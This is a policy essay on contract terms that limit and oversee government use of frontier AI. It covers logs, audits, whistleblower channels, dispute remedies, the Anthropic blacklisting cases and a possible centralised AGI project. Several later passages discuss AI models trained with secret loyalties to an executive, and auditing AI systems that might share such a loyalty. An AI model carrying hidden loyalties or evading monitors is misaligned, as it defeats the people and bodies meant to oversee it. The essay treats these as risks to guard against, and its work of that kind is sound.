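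Disagreements about price or permitted use need a similar rule. According to a Washington Post report summarised in UA.News' *Monopol kosmiczny i wpływ polityczny*, Musk complained that US forces were using Starshield to fly attack drones while paying for a cheaper plan meant for ground operations. Standard federal contracts require a supplier to keep working while the two sides resolve a dispute. Other transaction agreements impose that duty only if the parties write it in.

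A duty to continue service must still allow agreed use restrictions, or the developer would be as powerless as Google and Amazon reportedly are under Project Nimbus. The developer should be able to refuse a forbidden request while serving the rest, and to suspend all service in an emergency if an outside authoriser agrees. It should not be able to withdraw because its chief executive dislikes a customer's foreign policy. A supplier's concerns may be well founded, since some senior US officials shared Musk's fear of nuclear escalation in 2022. The contract could let the supplier raise such concerns immediately with both governments and leave the decision to them.

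## Logs, audits and disclosure to outside bodies

The public could not check who had the right to limit Starshield in Ukraine, and a breach of an AI contract could be just as hard to see. An agency that uses a model for something forbidden has a reason to keep quiet, and a developer may not want to accuse its largest customer. A contract can make a breach harder to hide by requiring disclosure to a third party, such as a court, an auditor or a legislative committee.

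Recent US contract terms, such as GSA's 72-hour rule, place reporting duties mostly on the supplier. The Pentagon's guidance on "unbiased" AI can also require contractors to document their safeguards and provide a way to report biased outputs, according to MeriTalk. Neither the GSA rule nor the Pentagon guidance is known to require an agency to disclose its own misuse to anyone outside the executive branch.

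### How 400 pages of contracts became public

Much of what the public knows about the Pentagon's agreements comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept requested the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government released more than 400 pages covering the July 2025 agreements and later amendments. Only OpenAI's contract concerned classified networks.

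The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as its reasons for redacting the newer deliverables. The missing "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment is the part most likely to show whether anyone can check compliance. The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network agreements in September, and no further release seems to have followed by early December.

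Even the released pages may not show what the parties agreed, because the Pentagon disowned one version of OpenAI's contract after releasing it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, told The Intercept that there might be "stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised to explain how the document got past the department's FOIA officers and lawyers, then stopped responding. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon supplied the final text. The government's own lawyer confirmed the wrong version, so an outsider has little chance of knowing which terms are in force.

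FOIA is also slow and leaves the first decision about secrecy to the agency. In an earlier case about the Pentagon's use of AI, a judge found that the department had not adequately explained why it withheld 5,000 pages from a journalist, according to Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024). But the judge denied both sides' motions, so the journalist still had to wait.

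A contract could avoid much of this by requiring notice of every amendment. Within five days of signing an amendment, the parties would send its full text to Congress's auditors at GAO and to cleared staff of the armed services committees. The public would see a numbered list showing each amendment's date and whether it loosened a limit on use. Ryan (2026), in *When the Guardrails Come Off*, similarly wants developers to report publicly which protections their government contracts include and which they have waived.

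Notice would at least involve Congress early. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) objected that OpenAI and the Pentagon had negotiated their safeguards in private, without congressional oversight. The parties could still evade the notice term by changing their practice but not the text, for example by quietly loosening a filter, so "amendment" should include waivers and changes to safeguard settings. They could also agree to delete the notice term, so its deletion should take effect only 30 days after the outside bodies learn of it. The parties could remove that delay too unless a statute prevented it.

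### Logs that an agency cannot quietly rewrite

Forethought proposes comprehensively logging government AI use and designating the logs as federal records. It argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people because they reason in writing and automatically leave records that other AI systems can check.

A log is useful evidence only if the agency can't secretly edit it after a scandal. The usual protection is a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of text, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if anyone changes an old entry, the hashes no longer match. The agency could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), every hour. An auditor can later recalculate the hashes from the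 log and compare them with the ones GAO holds.

This arrangement suits classified work because the requests and answers stay on the agency's network, which keeps military plans out of the developer's records. The hash doesn't reveal the requests or answers, provided the system adds random characters to each entry before hashing it so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents.

Hashes can show that a log entry was altered, but not that a request was never logged. The model should therefore be set up not to run when logging is off, and the company hosting it should report how many requests it processed. If the host counted 1,204,511 requests in a month and the log contains 1,204,300, someone has to explain the missing 211. If the agency hosts the model itself, it controls both numbers, and this check is much weaker.

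*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) already requires civilian agencies to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, and eventually to hash them regularly. But the rules are meant to catch intruders, and they exempt national security systems, where secret misuse would be hardest to discover.

Federal records law doesn't guarantee that agencies keep audit trails of their AI use. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. An audit trail becomes a record if, for example, an agency captures it for an investigation. Some products let users switch the trail off, and agencies may destroy certain short-lived records as soon as they no longer need them. Government Executive's *National Archives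 says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) dates the guidance to 21 August.

The U.S. Army (2025) had been stricter a year earlier, telling the owners of its systems to capture records generated through AI and to account for all user interactions, including prompts. It warned that people could use AI tools to get around records rules and FOIA on a large scale.

A contract could apply the stricter approach without new legislation. Under the Archives' guidance, material can count as a record if an agency must keep it to meet a legal obligation. A clause requiring the agency to keep complete logs for, say, seven years would create that obligation and make it hard to classify the logs as short-lived.

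### Alerts to a court or a committee

Forethought also suggests automatically flagging suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, ideally something like a congressional committee or the secret court that reviews foreign intelligence surveillance. The same method could flag suspicious requests from officials. The alert would give the time, the unit and the kind of request, and the recipient could then ask to read the full exchange in a secure room.

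The court has judges who handle classified material every day and do not answer to the president. But a contract can't give a federal court new powers, so Congress would have to authorise it to act on alerts. A committee can receive alerts without a new law. The contract should state in advance that named members and cleared staff may see the material, because otherwise each alert could start an argument about whether they need to know. A president could still try to withdraw that permission, but would have to do so in a way the committee would notice.

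A committee chair from the president's party might ignore an alert, so the senior member of the other party should receive it at the same time. If a network handles 200,000 requests a day and the classifier flags one in a thousand, the committee will get 200 alerts a day and soon stop reading them. Individual alerts should therefore cover only a few kinds of request, such as locating legislators, judges or election officials. Weekly totals would be enough for the rest.

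Staff could use a model to sort the alerts. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that an October 2026 agreement offers Claude at a discount to the legislative and judicial branches. But the secure environments the article mentions are for unclassified work, so a committee would need something else for classified alerts.

The agency's own labels should not decide what triggers an alert. In June 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs found that the department had not classed its "VA GPT" chat tool as high-impact because its leaders had compared such tools to a search engine. Washington Technology's *Disclosure for thee but not for me* (2026) points out that this let the department avoid federal oversight requirements, intentionally or not.

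### GAO and cleared reviewers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) already has some access to these deals. US law generally requires prototype agreements worth more than $5 million to let GAO examine the records of the companies involved, though there are exceptions and officials can waive the rule. The requirement would probably cover the July 2025 agreements, which have ceilings of $200 million each. GAO employs cleared auditors and can publish an unclassified version of a classified report.

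This right has limited use for AI, because a developer that keeps no logs has few relevant records to show. GAO can also request records from agencies, but the law restricts its power to compel access to some intelligence material. A contract should therefore give GAO direct access to the agency's log as well as the company's files. Even then, GAO's reports often take a year or more, and it can only recommend changes. Its reviews can still reveal problems, as when its work on arms sales exposed how few violations the State Department had reported to Congress.

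Faster checks require reviewers who are already in place. Ryan proposes independent technical bodies with security clearances and the authority to verify that safeguards work in classified deployments. Such reviewers could send test requests to the live system, check that nobody had switched off a classifier, and read a random sample of the log. They would report details to the committee and tell the developer only whether the agency had broken a particular term.

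Reviewers are vulnerable because they need security clearances, which the executive branch grants and can withdraw. In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to suspend clearances at several law firms that had represented his opponents. Reviewers should serve fixed terms. If the government suspends a reviewer's clearance, it should give the committee written reasons, and a replacement from a list agreed in advance should take over immediately.

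Outside reviewers also matter more as the government's internal checks weaken. Tillipman argues that the administration is removing rules that provided default protections and leaving more to individually negotiated deals. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive testing and contracting requirements, while retirements, buyouts and job cuts have left fewer staff with the time or skill to judge when a waiver is safe.

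### The external audits in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company agreed to monitor its models and have an internal team check the monitoring. An external auditor or evaluator will assess whether these controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

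The controls cover models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. None of these commitments covers what a government customer does with a model, so a developer could pass its audit even if an official used a properly working model to track protesters. Monitoring applies during "training and deployment", so an auditor could conceivably examine a model on a Pentagon network, but the accord doesn't promise the auditor a security clearance or access to the agency's logs.

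The accord could do more about AI models that are secretly loyal to a chief executive, because a thorough alignment audit should look for such loyalties. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies choose their own auditors, and that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. The accord is also voluntary, although Trump called it morally binding.

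The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those standards could still include a test for hidden loyalties. A government contract could then require the same auditor, with security clearance, to test the version the government uses and send the results to both GAO and the company's board.

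### Protected channels for whistleblowers

Logs and audits miss things that a person present would notice, such as why somebody wanted a list of names. OpenAI's cleared engineers, who can work inside combatant commands, may be well placed to notice misuse. US law protects defence contractors' employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to Congress, GAO or an inspector general. But it doesn't allow them to give classified information to someone without clearance, it excludes the intelligence agencies, and whether it applies to other transaction agreements is less certain. Breaking a negotiated use restriction may not be illegal, so an engineer who reported a breach could not be sure of protection.

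The contract could close part of this gap by letting employees on both sides report a breach of any use restriction. It should name cleared recipients for these reports in GAO, the inspector general's office and the committee, and override any confidentiality agreement that forbids such reports. The developer would promise not to dismiss an employee for reporting, and the agency would promise not to remove the employee's clearance without an outside review.

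Intelligence staff have a separate legal route to Congress through an inspector general and the head of their agency. It failed in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld for weeks a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. Forethought wants to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress, and a direct channel to committee staff would prevent an agency head from holding up a complaint this way.

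Inspectors general are not secure either. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including those at Veterans Affairs and Agriculture. Those two inspector general offices still published critical reports on AI in 2026.

### A forbidden search on a classified network

Suppose an officer at a combatant command has bought phone location records and asks OpenAI's model, on a classified network, where 40 American protest organisers sleep. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI repeated in July that its contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance. On the better reading, the March additions to the Pentagon agreement forbid even this smaller search.

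| Who might learn of it | Under the known terms | Under the proposed terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cleared staff | Perhaps, if a classifier flags the request | The same, with a protected way to report it |
| OpenAI's executives | Perhaps never, because of secrecy rules | Within ten days, but only which term the agency broke |
| Cleared reviewers | None are known to exist | From an alert, a report or a random sample |
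| Congressional committee | Only if somebody tells it | From the reviewers, within a day of their finding |
| GAO | Only if it happens to investigate | From the committee, with hashes to test the log |
| The public | From a leak, or perhaps a FOIA lawsuit | From a yearly count of confirmed breaches |

Under the known terms, the officer and a supervisor could easily be the only people who know about the search. If a classifier did flag it, Pentagon lawyers would probably be the first to decide whether the tracking was "deliberate". Tillipman notes that a supplier who disagreed would have to use a disputes process that takes months or years, and by then the officer would have the addresses. The redacted oversight section may provide a better check, but outsiders can't tell.

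Under the proposed terms, the officer might still word the requests so that the classifier misses them, but reviewers could find some by reading a random sample of the log. If the officer makes 50 requests about each organiser, the log contains 2,000 relevant entries. Reviewers who read one in every thousand entries would have about an 86% chance of seeing at least one of these, though they would also have to recognise it as forbidden. A single forbidden request would have only a 0.1% chance of being sampled, so for isolated misuse the contract would still depend on the classifier or on a colleague willing to report it.

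## What happens when one side breaks the terms

If a reviewer finds that an officer has breached the contract by using a model to track 40 protest organisers, somebody still has to make the agency stop. The developer's usual remedy is a claim for money, which takes months or years. The government can act against a developer much faster, partly through powers that don't come from the contract.

### Claims under an ordinary federal contract

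Under a FAR contract, a developer that thinks an agency has broken a use restriction starts by submitting a claim to the contracting officer, who works for that agency. The Contract Disputes Act gives the officer 60 days to decide a large claim or set a date for deciding it. A developer that loses can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year, and either route can take years.

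In the meantime, the developer usually has to keep performing. GSA applied this principle to software licences in 2018. A supplier that believes an agency has broken its licence may not suspend the agency's rights unless the contract allows it. Instead, the supplier must bring a claim and keep supplying the software.

Tillipman notes that the remedy at the end of this process is usually money. That works for a supplier whose customer hasn't paid, but it is a poor remedy when an agency breaks a use restriction. If the agency looks up where protesters live, for example, the developer loses almost nothing, and the protesters who are harmed are not parties to the contract. The developer could win after three years and receive next to nothing.

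If a private customer broke the terms, a company would ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. Injunctions are rarely available against the federal government for breach of contract. The Court of Federal Claims has little power to issue them in disputes over performance, and other federal courts generally refuse to hear what is really a contract claim against the United States. Under copyright law, a software company can often get an injunction against a customer who exceeds its licence, but a federal statute limits the company to money when the infringer is the government or a contractor acting for it.

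Secrecy can defeat even a claim for money. In January 1991 the Navy ended a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, saying that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas had defaulted. The companies replied that the government had withheld stealth technology they needed. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, and in 2011 the Supreme Court decided that if the courts could not try the dispute without exposing secrets, each side should keep the money it already held. The parties settled in 2014. A dispute over what an intelligence unit asked a model could easily be impossible to try for the same reason.

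### Ending the contract

When the government terminates a contract for convenience, it pays for the work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit the supplier expected on the rest. The supplier can challenge the decision by proving bad faith or an abuse of discretion, which is difficult. If the supplier breaks the contract, for example by cutting off service during an operation, the government can terminate for default and charge it the extra cost of a replacement. If a court later finds no default, it usually treats the termination as one for convenience, so the government still does not owe the supplier's lost profit.

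A developer normally has no matching right to end the contract. It can stop work if the government's breach is serious enough, but if a judge later decides that it wasn't, the developer is in default. Few lawyers would therefore advise a developer to cut off a defence ministry's service over the disputed meaning of the word "deliberate".

A developer could negotiate a right to terminate, but Tillipman points out that termination withdraws the technology entirely and comes after the forbidden use. The government might also keep using the technology anyway. She cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

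### Other transaction agreements and integrators

The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to other transaction agreements. The parties can copy its procedures or invent their own, and a right to terminate exists only if they include one. This is dangerous for a developer that signs in a hurry, but it also lets the developer negotiate who has to give way during a dispute. If the agreement has no dispute terms, the developer could probably still sue for money, but it might first have to litigate which court can hear the case.

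A developer that sells through an integrator is in a weaker position. It has no contract with the government, so it usually needs the integrator to bring any claim under the Contract Disputes Act on its behalf. The integrator would have to accuse its best customer. The developer could cut off the integrator, but that would punish a company that may have done nothing wrong and would also stop permitted work.

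A developer with no logs and no direct contract has few ways to check compliance except to ask, and the government can hold even that against it. An Anthropic executive questioned a military software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation, and Under Secretary Emil Michael later cited the episode as a reason to treat Anthropic as a threat. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nothing showed that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Dario Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it.

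### Powers the government holds outside the contract

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, lets a president require companies to accept and prioritise orders needed for national defence. In 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. A president could probably also use it to force an AI developer to keep supplying a model after the contract ends.

The act's power to force a developer to drop its use restrictions is less certain. The regulations let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company doesn't supply. A developer could argue that its usage policy is a regular term, and that a model without refusals is a product it has never sold. However, the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept an order it could otherwise reject.

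Two other statutes let officials exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Congress wrote the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that suppliers might insert malicious code into military systems. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

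| Power | What it can do to a developer | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make it accept and prioritise government orders | The company's regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department overrides them |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Exclude it from the Pentagon's national security systems | A written finding that nothing less intrusive would do, with an explanation to Congress |
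| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Exclude it from an agency's technology supply chain, even as a subcontractor | Notice and a chance to respond first, except in urgent cases |
| Debarment | Exclude it from new contracts across the government, usually for up to three years | Proof of misconduct or serious failure, with notice and a chance to respond |
| A ban on other companies dealing with it | Cut it off from private customers | The government conceded in the Anthropic case that no statute authorised this |

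Each power except the last has an ordinary use. A government should be able to remove a supplier that a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated, sometimes without warning. But for a developer trying to enforce a contract, the number of powers matters as much as their content, because officials who lose under one statute can try another.

### From a negotiation to a federal ban

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction on lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop all of them except its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December, Amodei and Michael traded draft language by email.

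On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or consider using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

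Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

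The official justification came afterwards. Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the draft contract.

By then agencies including the Treasury and the State Department had begun cutting Anthropic off. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

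The two sides were arguing over new terms, and neither had shown that the other had broken the existing contract. The case is therefore good evidence of what a government can do to a supplier that refuses a change, but weaker evidence of what would happen if an agency broke a restriction it had accepted.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under section 4713. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended the federal ban, Hegseth's boycott and the section 3252 designation. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

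On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges declined to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under section 4713. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had won an injunction against a separate designation, but the Pentagon could keep removing Claude under section 4713.

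### Two courts and two results

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" in a post, and Michael had complained in a memo about its hostility in the press. The government's response also went far beyond any security purpose, since it covered agencies with no role in national security.

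The judge held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government blacklisted it. The company could then have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that it could interfere with a model already running on Pentagon systems.

The judge read section 3252 as covering covert sabotage, which does not include a supplier openly insisting on its terms. Hegseth had also stated that no less intrusive measure was available but had not discussed any, and the required risk assessment had come from the wrong under secretary. The government's changing reasons during the case also counted against it.

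Anthropic lost one important claim because Lin held that it had not shown the president lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies to stop using a product.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* predicted that the government would appeal. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, published after the September ruling, reports that the California court had granted a permanent injunction and that nothing had happened in the case since.

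On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the outcome depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority concluded that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, within the meaning of section 4713, by training it to refuse certain tasks.

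| Issue | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No |
| Less intrusive measures | Hegseth never seriously considered them | He could reasonably prefer a "clean break" |
| Skipped procedures | Serious enough to help invalidate the designation | Harmless, because they would not have changed the decision |
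| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Speech | Officials retaliated for public criticism | The cause was the refusal of a contract term |
| Result | Designation, boycott and federal ban blocked | Exclusion from Pentagon work stands |

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252, and the difference in wording explains much of the split. But the two courts drew opposite conclusions on speech and due process from largely the same events.

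On the question of speech, the evidence supports each court in part. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned a contract term and came two days before Amodei's public statement, which supports the D.C. Circuit's explanation that the Pentagon removed Claude over a contract dispute. But such a dispute does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor could not buy it for unrelated work. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

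The ruling has serious consequences for other developers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the government could now designate an online software provider merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay. OpenAI's classifiers, which the company says it can update at its own discretion, seem to fit the majority's definition at least as well as Claude's refusals do. At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Axios. She warned in her dissent that the government could punish any contractor for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

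Drafting can reduce this risk a little. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon feared losing functions it considered "contractually authorized and necessary". If the contract listed each kind of request the model will refuse, the Pentagon would find it harder to argue that a refused task was authorised. The list would be useful evidence in court but not a guarantee, because an agency generally can't give up by contract a power that Congress gave it.

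Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The exclusion remains in force unless the full court takes the case.

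### What the California ruling does and does not protect

If Judge Lin's ruling stands, a developer can criticise the government's plans for AI in public, even during contract talks, without losing unrelated business as punishment. Officials who want to blacklist a domestic company must normally warn it and hear its response first, and must follow the procedures in the statute they use. The lawsuit also forced the government to disclose its reasons.

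The ruling does not give a developer the right to keep a contract. Lin's March injunction left the Pentagon free to switch from Claude to another supplier by lawful means, and in August she repeated that it may choose any AI vendor. She also did not require the government to accept a use restriction. Anthropic won nearly every claim in California, but the Pentagon had stopped using its products by October, so Anthropic's two limits no longer apply to anything on the department's classified networks.

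A more careful administration could also achieve much of the same result without leaving evidence of its motives. Hegseth announced his on social media, but an official who declines to renew a contract doesn't have to explain why. Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce its boycott by quietly refusing future work to companies that ignored it. When she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

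An industry source told Nextgov/FCW in April that other contractors feared being disqualified for past decisions or public stances rather than for bad work, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. A company that has watched a rival spend months in court may give up a restriction without being threatened.

### The backlash against OpenAI

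Public pressure changed OpenAI's Pentagon contract much faster than any court did. After OpenAI announced the agreement on 27 February, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. Sam Altman admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". By 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had added the sentences on domestic surveillance. Tillipman attributes the change to the backlash, not to legal review.

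OpenAI and the Pentagon reached an agreement in three days, while a contracting officer has 60 days just to respond to a claim. OpenAI was unusually vulnerable to pressure because its users could switch to a rival in minutes and its researchers could easily find other jobs. The Pentagon also had reason to agree because it had just banned the only frontier model on its classified networks.

This kind of pressure works only on terms that people can read. OpenAI's staff and users could object because the company had published parts of its agreement, but they would never hear of a forbidden search on a classified network. The pressure also pushes companies to write new terms quickly rather than carefully, which may explain why the new sentences left so much room for argument.

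Employee protests at Google have had mixed results. In 2018 several thousand employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, and other companies took over the work. In 2026 Google signed a classified deal despite its employees' objections.

Executives can also limit what staff protest achieves. After the backlash, Altman told OpenAI's staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." Staff will have even less leverage if AI takes over more of their work, a change Forethought also warns about in armies and ministries.

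### Terms that would act before the harm

Most of these remedies fail because the disputed use continues while the parties argue. A contract could instead require **suspension pending review**. Once the developer gives notice that a use appears to break a restriction, the agency would have to stop that use within an hour, while all its other work with the model continued. The command would have to stop using the model to search for protest organisers, but could keep using it to translate documents and plan deliveries.

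The agency could override the suspension to protect life if a named official signed a statement of the reasons. To discourage frivolous notices, the contract could end automatic suspension for a developer that lost three reviews in a year. That developer would then have to persuade a reviewer before a suspension took effect.

The developer would need logs and alerts to learn of a prohibited use. If the government runs the model itself, only the agency can carry out the suspension. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon could cite the developer's right to suspend as a supply-chain risk. A president could also try to override the suspension with an order under the Defense Production Act. An automatic suspension would still make officials take one of these last two steps, both of which leave a written record.

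**Expedited arbitration** would settle the dispute quickly. The parties could choose five arbitrators with security clearances when they sign the contract, and any three available would give a provisional ruling within 24 hours and a final one within ten days. They should be able to order the agency to stop the disputed use and delete the results, since stopping a search does little good if an officer keeps the list of addresses it produced. They would interpret the contract and leave the courts to decide whether a surveillance programme is constitutional.

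Federal law lets agencies agree to binding arbitration, though they have seldom been keen to. The agreement must set a maximum award, and the agency must first issue guidance in consultation with the attorney general. The executive could also withdraw an arbitrator's security clearance, so the contract should let the remaining arbitrators continue without a replacement. If the agency ignored the award, the developer would have to ask a court to enforce it, and the government could again claim state secrets. The court would have less reason to examine anything secret if the arbitrators issued a short unclassified order requiring only that the agency stop using the model for a numbered task.

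**Agreed damages** are a sum set in the contract for a breach, so the developer doesn't have to prove its loss. Courts enforce such terms only if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the harm rather than a penalty. A developer could point to the OpenAI boycott as evidence that forbidden surveillance would drive away customers and staff, though this loss would be difficult to quantify. The contract would also need a cap, because agencies can't promise open-ended payments that Congress has not funded.

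A capped payment would barely deter a defence department. Five million dollars is less than 0.001 per cent of the Pentagon's annual budget, and it would come from taxpayers, not from the officer who ordered the search. Agreed damages are better suited to breaches by the developer. If a chief executive cut off service without justification, the company would owe a sum that rose every hour, and the executive probably owns shares in it. Losing access would deter an agency more than paying would. The contract could bar the office responsible for a confirmed breach from using the model for 30 days, while the rest of the department kept its access.

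## Contracts for a joint or government-led AI project

The remedies discussed so far assume that the developer and the government customer are separate, so that each can refuse the other or take it to court. That separation weakens if a government funds, hosts or directs frontier development. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive work. Forethought considered a single centralised project a real possibility because the leading developers were all in the United States.

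### What a single project removes

When several developers are about equally good, an army can use one company's models to monitor another's, but if a single project had a long lead, there would be no comparable models to monitor its own. Forethought points out that such a project would know far more than anyone else about creating and detecting secret loyalties. Its audits would be unreliable because the AI systems carrying them out might share the loyalty they were looking for. Without competition for customers, the project would also have less reason to share its best models.

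Secrecy would probably increase as well. In 1943, a Senate committee led by Harry Truman began asking about an enormous, unexplained plant at Hanford, Washington. The secretary of war asked Truman to stop, and he agreed. He got a full briefing on the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945.

A president who controls the project can choose who runs it, rather than relying on a company to supply a model. The executive branch is then responsible for holding itself to any use restriction in the project's internal rules. If one company does the work, vendor lock-in may also strengthen that company's chief executive.

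Centralising AI development in one project could ease the race between developers, allow more spending on safety and better protect model weights from foreign spies. Forethought advises against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce such risks, and recommends building in protections against a coup if development is centralised.

### Terms for a centralised project

Forethought expects that a government would design such a project in response to a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. It therefore wants someone to draft the terms in advance. The table combines the proposals from Forethought's two publications.

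| Term | How it would work | Mainly restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Divided decision rights | A board drawn from several institutions; the legislature approves senior appointments and dismissals; several people approve the most serious decisions | Head of government and the project's director |
| Several developers with guaranteed access | Licensed companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them | The lead company and its chief executive |
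| Mandatory outside audits | Independent experts inspect the models and how the project trains them | The lead company and the agency in charge |
| Oversight that works under classification | Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied governments can see secret work | Head of government and the agency in charge |
| Expiry date | The project ends unless the legislature renews it | The whole executive branch |

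The licensed developers matter most for enforcement. An agency is unlikely to sue itself, but a company with a contractual right to the newest model has a reason to complain if officials withhold it. The contract should guarantee each company the same version on the same day, and enough computing power to run it. But because all the companies would be selling versions of one underlying model, a secret loyalty trained into it could reach every customer.

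The audits therefore have to cover training. Forethought suggests dividing development among separate teams, so that the people who write a model's rules do not also train it. Hashing the weights immediately after training and storing the hashes in several places could guard against later tampering.

Congress dealt with the problem of secrecy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five members of one party from either chamber. The civilian commission that took over the nuclear programme had to keep this committee "fully and currently informed", so members no longer depended on a cabinet secretary's willingness to brief them. But the committee became an enthusiastic promoter of nuclear power, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI project should answer to at least two outside bodies, in case one grows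 too close to it.

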